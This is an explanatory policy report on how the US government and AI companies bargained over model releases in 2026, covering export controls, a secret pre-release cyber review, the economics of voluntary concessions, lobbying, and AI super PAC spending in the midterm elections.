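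Neither office has a statutory power to stop a company from releasing software, but OpenAI agreed anyway. On 26 June it announced a staggered rollout, planned to start with 20 partners, in which the government had to clear customers before they got access. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer". The administration approved a broad launch on 7 July, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman described the talks that led to OpenAI's unspecified "many changes" as a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

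OpenAI might have agreed without any threat, since it had its own reasons to avoid a security disaster. But when the request arrived, Anthropic's best models were offline for every customer worldwide, and officials didn't have to mention this. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* said cooperation at that point didn't seem "all that voluntary".

Some of the President's allies disliked the new approach. David Sacks, Trump's former AI and cryptocurrency adviser, warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A company that objects to a restriction may therefore find people close to the White House to argue its case.

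### Pre-release review

Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June, was supposed to formalize such contacts. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a process with AI developers.

The government first uses classified tests to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", which isn't a pass-or-fail judgment. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The tests concern only cyber capabilities, so other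 dangers, such as an ability to help design a pathogen, wouldn't make a model a covered one.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models and safeguards. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

It's unclear what happens after a bad result. The order doesn't give anyone the power to block a release, and the administration has kept the detailed framework secret. Officials can ask for changes or a smaller launch, as they did with GPT-5.6. If a company refuses, Commerce could consider sending another export control letter. The review is voluntary, but a developer that skips it can't be sure how officials will react.

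Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to discuss a draft of the framework. Google had already given the government a cybersecurity model before releasing it in July. The White House finalized the framework later in August but still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most developers of open-source models had not seen the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while a small competitor may not learn that the rules affect it until an official contacts it.

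### Permits and presidential attention

Federal permits are a slower way to apply pressure. A data centre may need one if its builders want to fill in wetlands, or a lease if it stands on federal land. An official who can speed up an approval can also delay it. But states and local governments issue most of the permits a data centre needs, and there is no clear public example of the administration holding back a federal permit to influence a model.

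The President needs no legal authority to praise or attack a company. During the Pentagon dispute, Trump accused Anthropic on social media of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. A post like that is lawful, but it may frighten customers and investors, and every agency learns from it how the President feels. The government faces legal risk if an agency later punishes the company and a judge treats the President's words as evidence of the motive. Praise is legally safer, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to want a friendly appearance at the White House.

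### Government by individual deals

There is a serious case for letting officials act this way. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, while the Commerce Department acted within three days of a release. If Fable 5 had really given attackers a new weapon, a court case or public consultation would have come far too late. The government also knows things it can't publish, such as which of its systems are vulnerable and what foreign intelligence services are trying to do. Officials can also adjust a private arrangement as they learn more. Commerce restored some organizations' access to Mythos 5 before it withdrew the controls, which would have been harder under a statute that simply allowed or banned a model.

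The government can easily defend keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify, because the government could, without revealing the questions, publish who conducts the review, what consequences different kinds of results have, and how a company can appeal. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

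The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both write the standard and apply it with no outside check, and for setting no public criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models independently. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would take more time and money but preserve most of the secrecy, so the need for secrecy can't by itself justify the present arrangement.

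Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. It may have had good reasons to send Anthropic a binding letter but only make a request of OpenAI, since Fable 5 was already on sale with a reported jailbreak and GPT-5.6 had not yet launched. But Frenkel and Swanson pointed out that the administration had now targeted Anthropic twice, first with the Pentagon's label and then with the export controls. No public evidence shows that the first dispute caused the second. A published standard would have made it easier to test the suspicion that it did, which would also have helped the officials if the suspicion was unfounded.

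A company that thinks a decision is wrong has little chance of a quick appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions like Lutnick's from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A standard clause in the June executive order prevents anyone from enforcing it against the government. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, and Anthropic won one, but that took more than five months. Few companies would wait that long to put a model back on sale if an agreement could do it in three weeks.

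Private contact with officials can also weaken a policy. In late May the White House was ready to sign an earlier version of the order and had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony, but it abruptly postponed the signing, Tech Policy Press reported. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, wrote that the order already disclaimed any mandatory authority and "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". (Rozenshtein now works at Anthropic.) The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). It's hard to prove which calls led to which changes, but the companies got a much shorter review without any public debate.

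Jassy's apparent role in the June case could also teach other companies that a call to the right official can take a competitor's product off the market. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Its researchers may have reported a jailbreak simply because they thought it was dangerous, and a good system would encourage such reports. A rule about who may submit evidence, and when the accused company gets to see it, would reduce the temptation to use reports against competitors.

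### Why concessions to the White House look attractive

A company that satisfies the Commerce Secretary may get its product back within days, while winning over a member of Congress gains it only one vote out of 535. The company can offer things that cost it fairly little, such as early access, engineers' time or spare computing power, whereas a few weeks without its best model could send customers to a rival for good. Anthropic and OpenAI had even more to lose from an unexplained government ban because both were planning stock market listings.

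Anthropic can't settle the matter permanently, because Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls and the commitments he obtained extend to future models. It therefore has a reason to keep officials satisfied at every release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the clearance of GPT-5.6 described the government and the leading companies as negotiating public access "case-by-case, in real time". The bargaining continued in the autumn with the Accord and the deadlines its signatories later agreed with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported, for example, that the signatories are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

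The administration can also offer companies favours, including its campaign against state AI laws. Because it can get test access, staff time and computing power by agreement, it has less need to ask Congress for a statute that would also limit its discretion. Some companies may like that arrangement, especially if they have good contacts in Washington. After its experience in June, however, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

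## Why would a company concede anything before a law requires it?

Anthropic's best products were already off the market when it promised the Commerce Department early access to its models in June 2026. Most companies that make concessions are under less pressure, because nobody has ordered them to do anything and the law they fear may never pass. In the 1990s, economists studied why such companies concede anything, mainly in polluting industries. Their central answer is that a company will accept some burden now to avoid the risk of a much larger one later.

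### Bargaining under the threat of a law

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator and a polluting company negotiate over how far the company will cut its emissions. If they fail to agree, a law may follow, with a probability that neither side can change. Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists. The deal is generally more demanding when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the deal can reach the level of emissions cuts that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed. With several companies, some may hold back and hope that the others' promises satisfy the regulator, which makes a deal less likely.

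Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, model when a company and a regulator will each sign a voluntary deal. If the company has done nothing so far, it signs when C(a) ≤ p × C(L), where C(a) is the cost of the deal, C(L) is the cost of the law and p is the probability that the law passes. The regulator signs when the deal's benefit is at least p times the law's benefit, minus what the regulator would have spent on getting the law passed.

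Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's protective effort, such as testing models or building safeguards, costs the square of the amount of effort. Each extra unit then costs more than the last. A law would require an effort of 10, at a cost of 100, and has a 25% chance of passing. If the company waits, its expected cost is 25, so it will accept any deal that costs up to 25, which means an effort of up to 5. If the public waits, it gets an effort of 10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, or 2.5 on average. Any deal for an effort between 2.5 and 5 therefore leaves both sides better off.

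| Chance that the law passes | Average effort if the public waits | Most effort the company will accept in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | 2 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 49% | 4.9 | 7 |
| 81% | 8.1 | 9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

The range of possible deals is widest when the law has a 25% chance of passing, and it disappears when the law is certain. The outcome within that range depends on which side bargains better. If the company does, it will promise barely more than 2.5, which costs it just over 6 instead of an expected 25. Such a deal is only slightly better for the public than waiting.

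The example depends on each extra unit of effort costing more than the last. If every unit cost 10, the company would offer at most 2.5, which is what the public gets by waiting. Rising costs are fairly plausible for AI, since holding back a finished model for months costs much more than running a standard set of tests.

The example also assumes that the public values every unit of effort equally, which may be wrong for AI safety. Suppose a safeguard must reach an effort of 6 to stop a determined attacker. Then a deal at 5 gives the public no protection, while waiting gives it a 25% chance of protection. Someone who thinks partial safeguards are useless against advanced AI should therefore reject deals that someone who thinks they help could reasonably accept.

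### Broken promises and vanishing threats

So far the company in the example has kept its word. If it pledges an effort of 5 but delivers only 40% of that, the public gets 2, which is less than the 2.5 it would have got on average by waiting, and the company pays 4 instead of 25. For the public to do at least as well as by waiting, the company has to deliver at least half of a pledge of 5, or five-sixths of a pledge of 3.

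If the threat disappears once the two sides have signed, perhaps because the bill's sponsors move on to other work, the company loses only some reputation by breaking its promise. Its best choice is then to make zero effort, and the public has given up an average of 2.5 in exchange for a promise the company doesn't keep.

Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, studied this problem. Almost no voluntary agreements with polluters are legally binding, so a regulator who catches a company cheating can only go back to the legislature. The company compares the cost of keeping its promise now with the cost of a law later, giving less weight to later costs. In the example, if a breach brings back the 25% chance of a law and the company counts future costs at 80% of present ones, cheating has an expected cost of 20. The company will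 therefore break a pledge that costs 5 but keep one that costs at most about 4.5. If the chance of a law after a breach falls to 4%, the largest pledge worth keeping costs about 1.8. To postpone legislation, a company may even sign an agreement it doesn't mean to keep.

Lobbying makes the problem worse because it weakens the future law and therefore the penalty for cheating. Still, Glachant found in the published version of this work, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, that unenforceable deals can be better for society than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side heavily discounts the future. This is partly because the law would have been so poor.

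A company can also reduce the threat of a law before any negotiation starts. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator has to work to get a law passed, and works less hard if the company has already acted. Suppose the company in the example voluntarily adopts an effort of 1 and the chance of a law drops from 25% to 15%. The most it would then accept in a deal falls from 5 to just under 4. For this reason, early self-regulation makes society worse off in the model when a negotiated deal follows, though it makes society better off when the regulator can only legislate. If officials can influence only how strict a law is, and not whether it passes, early self-regulation has no effect on society's welfare.

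### Giving citizens less reason to organize

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) drops the assumption that a law has a fixed probability of passing. In its model, citizens decide whether campaigning for a law is worth the effort.

In a model by Maxwell and colleagues, identical companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and they can't reverse that choice. Consumers, who dislike both pollution and high prices, then decide whether to organize. Organizing is costly because they have to learn how the pollution affects them, find each other and agree on what to demand. Maxwell and colleagues set this cost at zero for companies, since there are few of them and they know what regulation would cost. If consumers organize, both sides lobby, and the government may require further cuts. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods. A given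 cut costs the same whether it is voluntary or required, so a company can gain from acting early only through the effect on politics.

The companies can cut pollution just enough that consumers don't find it worthwhile to organize. The harder it is to organize, the less the companies need to do, and if it is hard enough, they do nothing because no campaign is coming. When organizing is very easy, satisfying consumers may cost so much that the companies would rather fight. If the companies don't coordinate, they can head off a law in fewer situations, because each wants the others to pay.

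When companies head off a law this way, consumers end up better off than if they had fought for one, partly because they save the time and money they would have spent on lobbying. Voluntary pollution cuts would reduce the government's eventual requirement, but by less than one for one, so fighting would now win consumers a larger total cut than before. If they still choose not to fight, they must prefer what they already have. This result requires that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's extra lobbying works. Consumers are also better off only relative to what politics would have produced, which in this model is weaker than the ideal rule, and self-regulation can leave pollution even further from that ideal.

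The assumption that companies can't reverse their voluntary measures fits AI poorly. Maxwell and colleagues had in mind measures like building cleaner equipment into a factory, but an AI company can switch off a software safeguard in an afternoon. Citizens who decide not to push for a law because of such a safeguard may have to organize a year later.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals that American manufacturers could still release without limits. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers measured the threat of regulation in each state by membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with more members per resident had lower releases per dollar of industrial output, even after the researchers adjusted for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. This fits the theory,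 but companies in those states may also have been responding to customers or the prospect of lawsuits.

Experiments give more direct evidence that small concessions can discourage demands for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested how voters, activists and government officials reacted to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules, especially when every company in an industry took part. If people react the same way to voluntary AI commitments, six companies signing one Accord may discourage legislation more than six separate pledges would.

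### Other reasons to concede

A company may make a concession that it would have made even without the threat of a law. Customers may pay more for a product they trust, good employees may prefer a careful employer, and investors may see less risk. Fleckinger and Glachant separate these market motives from political ones, and count as costly effort only what a company does beyond the steps that are already profitable. By that standard, some of what AI companies describe as concessions may have required no costly effort. For example, a business customer won't buy a coding agent that breaks into other people's systems, so its developer would have tried to fix the problem anyway.

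Following an industry code may also help a company in court. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compare membership of such a code to insurance, because after an accident the company can argue that it followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent. But breaking the code can count against the company under deception law. Legislators rarely have time to invent technical rules, so a voluntary standard can also become the template for a later law. A company that already follows the standard then won't have to change much.

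A company may also support a safety measure because it hurts competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Innes and Sam (2008), citing Salop and Scheffman (1983), list it among the reasons why companies join voluntary environmental programmes. Suppose that a compulsory outside audit costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. The large company may gain more than it spends on its own audit if the start-up closes.

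The audit may still be a good idea, so showing that a company benefits from a rule doesn't reveal why the company supports it. Better evidence comes from cases where sincere concern for safety and the desire for a competitive advantage would lead a company to act differently. A company that cares about safety should pay for the audit before its rivals have to, and continue after it becomes clear that they won't follow. It should welcome a cheaper audit that works equally well, or public money to help small developers pay for theirs, since neither makes anyone less safe. It should also accept rules that fall mainly on itself, such as limits on the very largest models. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would resist all of this, and would probably lose interest in the rule if it struggled to comply itself. Internal emails about which competitors a rule would hurt would be even stronger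 evidence.

Anthropic's support for a statutory power to block unsafe models is hard to classify by this test. Officials would probably use the power on Anthropic's models before those of smaller developers, which suggests the support is sincere. But after the improvised ban in June, any predictable procedure would have looked good by comparison.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

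The best-known test of self-regulation comes from the chemical industry, which was even less popular than AI is now. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes across industries, noted that trade associations impose these codes only where the public and government think an industry lacks self-control, can't be trusted or is inherently unsafe.

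The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to join. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to reduce their waste continually but set no amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded itself once a year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature, but no outside check was required. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

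King and Lenox used federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 did by 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

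Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly after joining than non-members did. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies mostly on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The researchers therefore warned against concluding that the programme made its members worse, but they found no sign that it helped them.

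Some possible explanations are innocent. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The study also didn't measure everything the codes covered, such as preparation for emergencies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. However, non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care protected its members quite well, whether or not it helped the people living near their plants.

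In 2002, the industry responded to the research by pointing out that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King has said that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Critics with good data may therefore be able to improve a voluntary programme, though in this case it took more than ten years.

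### When a concession helps the public

Concessions are most likely to help the public when a credible threat backs them. According to Tuck School of Business, King says effective programmes use the threat of government regulation, or pressure from nongovernmental organizations, to discipline their members. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's safety institute, which had a federal regulator behind it, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the regulator its own findings about a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

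A deal doesn't prove that there was a serious threat of regulation. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, points out that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already blocked anything stronger. A company may then be agreeing to do what it would have done anyway. If the November 2026 elections have made a federal AI law more likely, legislators should now be able to get more concessions from companies in return for waiting.

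Outsiders also need to be able to check the promise. RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015) found that most voluntary schemes have limited effects and recommended measurable targets with open monitoring and reporting. The RSPB is a conservation charity that campaigns on these issues, but its advice fits what happened in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could do their study only because a federal law made companies report their toxic releases, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries, as it still is in AI. A promise to give outside testers a model 30 days before its release is at least easy to check, unlike a promise to put safety first.

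The threat also has to remain after a company makes a deal. Legislators could keep a bill ready and set a date for voting on it, or pass a law that takes effect only if companies miss a published target. But companies may have to change their technology or management to meet an agreement, and they are unlikely to do so voluntarily if they expect officials to change the rules afterwards, as *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2017) argues. The threat therefore works best when it will be carried out only if the company breaks the agreement. The Commerce Department's power to restore its controls on Anthropic's models comes close to this, but the terms are secret, so Congress and the public can't tell what would count as a breach.

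Trading voluntary promises for federal preemption would fail this test if Congress preempted state laws without setting a federal standard. State legislators are the most likely to act against a company that breaks its promises, and they would lose the power to do so just as the promises began.

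## How do companies use lobbying and election money?

A company that fears a new law can offer concessions or spend money to make the law less likely. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, spent $37.6 million on congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about the same amount on federal lobbying over almost three years.

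### What lobbying disclosures show

Those three companies spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis of the companies' filings by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Their total since the start of 2024 was about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026.

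Older technology companies spend more. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Google's parent, Alphabet, roughly $15 million, though these sums cover every subject the two companies lobby on, including tax and privacy. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* reports that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI hired 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Many lobbyists have several clients, so this doesn't mean that 307 people were working full time on AI.

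The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies and lobbying firms to file quarterly reports that name their lobbyists, estimate their spending, and list the issues and bills they lobbied on and the chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met or say what they asked for, so companies on opposite sides of a bill could file nearly identical reports. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can meet with many senators without registering. The federal totals also mostly leave out spending on think tanks, advertising to the public and state lobbying.

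Not all of the increase can be counted as money for heading off regulation. Nvidia has a lot at stake in the rules on chip exports, and Anthropic spent much of 2026 in disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October, so even a company that wanted stricter rules would have needed more lobbyists to follow them all.

### The Austin trip

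Lobbyists need time with the aides who draft and revise legislation. In May 2026, a nonprofit called the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The institute's parent is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that lobbies for federal law to override state AI laws.

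The guests were few but influential. They included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to Republican whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who help lead the House Democrats' AI task force.

House rules allow a private sponsor to pay for a trip connected with an aide's work if the Ethics Committee approves it in advance and the aide discloses it afterwards. A sponsor that employs lobbyists can generally pay only for a one-day event, while one that employs none can pay for up to four days within the United States. This difference may explain why the institute, rather than the trade association, paid for the trip. The rule is meant to limit lobbyists' hospitality, but it does little if a lobbying organization can set up a separate nonprofit to host.

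Four days after the aides returned from their trip, Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill to override state AI laws for three years. The trip can't explain much of the text, since a 269-page bill takes more than four days to write, but the timing looks bad. The draft also required large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year. The trade association praised it even though the association and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards. By November Trahan wanted to preserve stronger state laws, so the industry had lost ground with one of the draft's two sponsors.

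The trip may still have been useful to the companies. Aides who have spent three days with a company's staff know whom to call with a technical question, and the answer may shape an amendment. Consumer groups can rarely afford to take a dozen aides on a trip like this.

There is good experimental evidence that campaign donations help people get access to policymakers. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an activist group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members. All the members who would attend had donated to campaigns, but only some offices, chosen at random, learned this. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often in those offices. The experiment doesn't show that a meeting changes anyone's vote.

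### The election committees

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

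The network passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In October it added a committee for candidates who favour data centres. Sources disagree on how much it has raised. Citation Needed counts $80.8 million, while *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives $125 million. The network had announced more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the gap may be money in Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

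Public First, the main rival network, campaigns for stronger AI safeguards and also has an arm for each party. By 1 December its Democratic arm had spent $18.49 million on races (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*) and its Republican arm had spent $7.88 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*). Their total of about $26.4 million was 70% of what Leading the Future spent. By October, money was plainly being spent on both sides, contrary to an AI safety campaigner's claim to the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

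Most of Public First's money comes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, to which Anthropic has given $40 million. Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" of AI policy, WYSU (2026) reported. It also barred the use of its money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By early November, it had passed roughly $24 million to its super PACs, which other donors' gifts could have covered. But Anthropic's money can pay for staff and issue campaigns that those donors would otherwise have had to fund, leaving more of their money for elections.

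The public doesn't know who most of those other donors are. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized this secrecy among groups that campaign for more transparency from AI companies. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics also suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit the company. Anthropic might, for instance, cope with strict rules more easily than its smaller rivals.

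Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to the Intercept's analysis, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. One watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network didn't answer the Intercept's request for comment.

Meta built a separate operation and planned to spend $65 million on the midterms, Common Dreams reported, citing the *New York Times*. Much of this effort concerned state politics, where legislators were passing AI laws while Congress wasn't. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* describes one Meta-linked committee set up to support or oppose state and local candidates. Yet by June Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million, and two committees holding $65 million had spent nothing, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

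### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. By Citation Needed's count, that was nearly all the network spent opposing candidates in that election cycle.

Bores warned that the attack would deter other legislators from trying to regulate AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Other AI donors then supported him. Public First spent about $15 million, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the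 candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

Some of the advertisements against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the US immigration authorities. Bores said he had quit over concerns about that work. One of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir, so the donors presumably didn't object to the company. A link to immigration raids was likely to lose Bores more votes in a Manhattan Democratic primary than his support for an AI safety law.

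Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat and found that political networks on both sides of the AI regulation debate often run ads that don't mention AI. Leading the Future paid for an ad in Utah praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and for one in Texas promoting the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Texas ad praised technology investment as a way to "defeat China" and cost about $372,000 to air. Gober won his nomination, but that doesn't mean the district's Republicans voted for light AI regulation. Public First also ran ads for and against Trump, depending on the audience.

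Bores finished second in the primary on 23 June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centre construction. If Leading the Future spent its $8.2 million to keep supporters of AI regulation out of that seat, it did not succeed.

It isn't clear that the money hurt Bores. He was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin told Axios that the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin isn't neutral, and a candidate may rise in the polls because voters get to know him. But Bores also said that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, and Leading the Future didn't celebrate his defeat in its statement on the result. Public First spent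 nearly twice as much as its opponent and lost. Nobody can tell from one race how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed away.

### The November elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, Sataua reported, citing Molly White's tracker. That was a record for the industry, but total political advertising for the midterms had passed $11 billion by the end of October. Most of the AI money went into primaries, where turnout is lower and voters can't choose by party. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, Sledge found, and about 42% of that went toward supporting or opposing Bores.

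The AI super PACs were much more cautious in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had probably realized how unpopular AI had become. A committee can also save money for the next Congress.

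The following competitive races drew money from one of the two main networks. The figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua, Citation Needed and White, 2026).

| Race | Spending by the two networks | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Sam Forstag (Democrat); Flint conceded |
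| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Jared Moskowitz |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
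| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Pete Ricketts |

Democrats won six of these seven races, regardless of which network had supported them or their opponents. Picking the Democrat in every race would have worked better than either network's choices. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the national result to a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Most of the Republicans the AI networks supported would probably have struggled in that climate regardless of who funded them.

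Still, AI money may have become a burden in some places. In South Carolina, the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election race, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. There is no good way to separate any effect of AI money from the national swing without a similar race that had none. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

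The networks can still advertise a respectable success rate, because a super PAC can add to its wins by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed victory in 86 of its 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of the super PAC's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

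### Personal gifts and company policy

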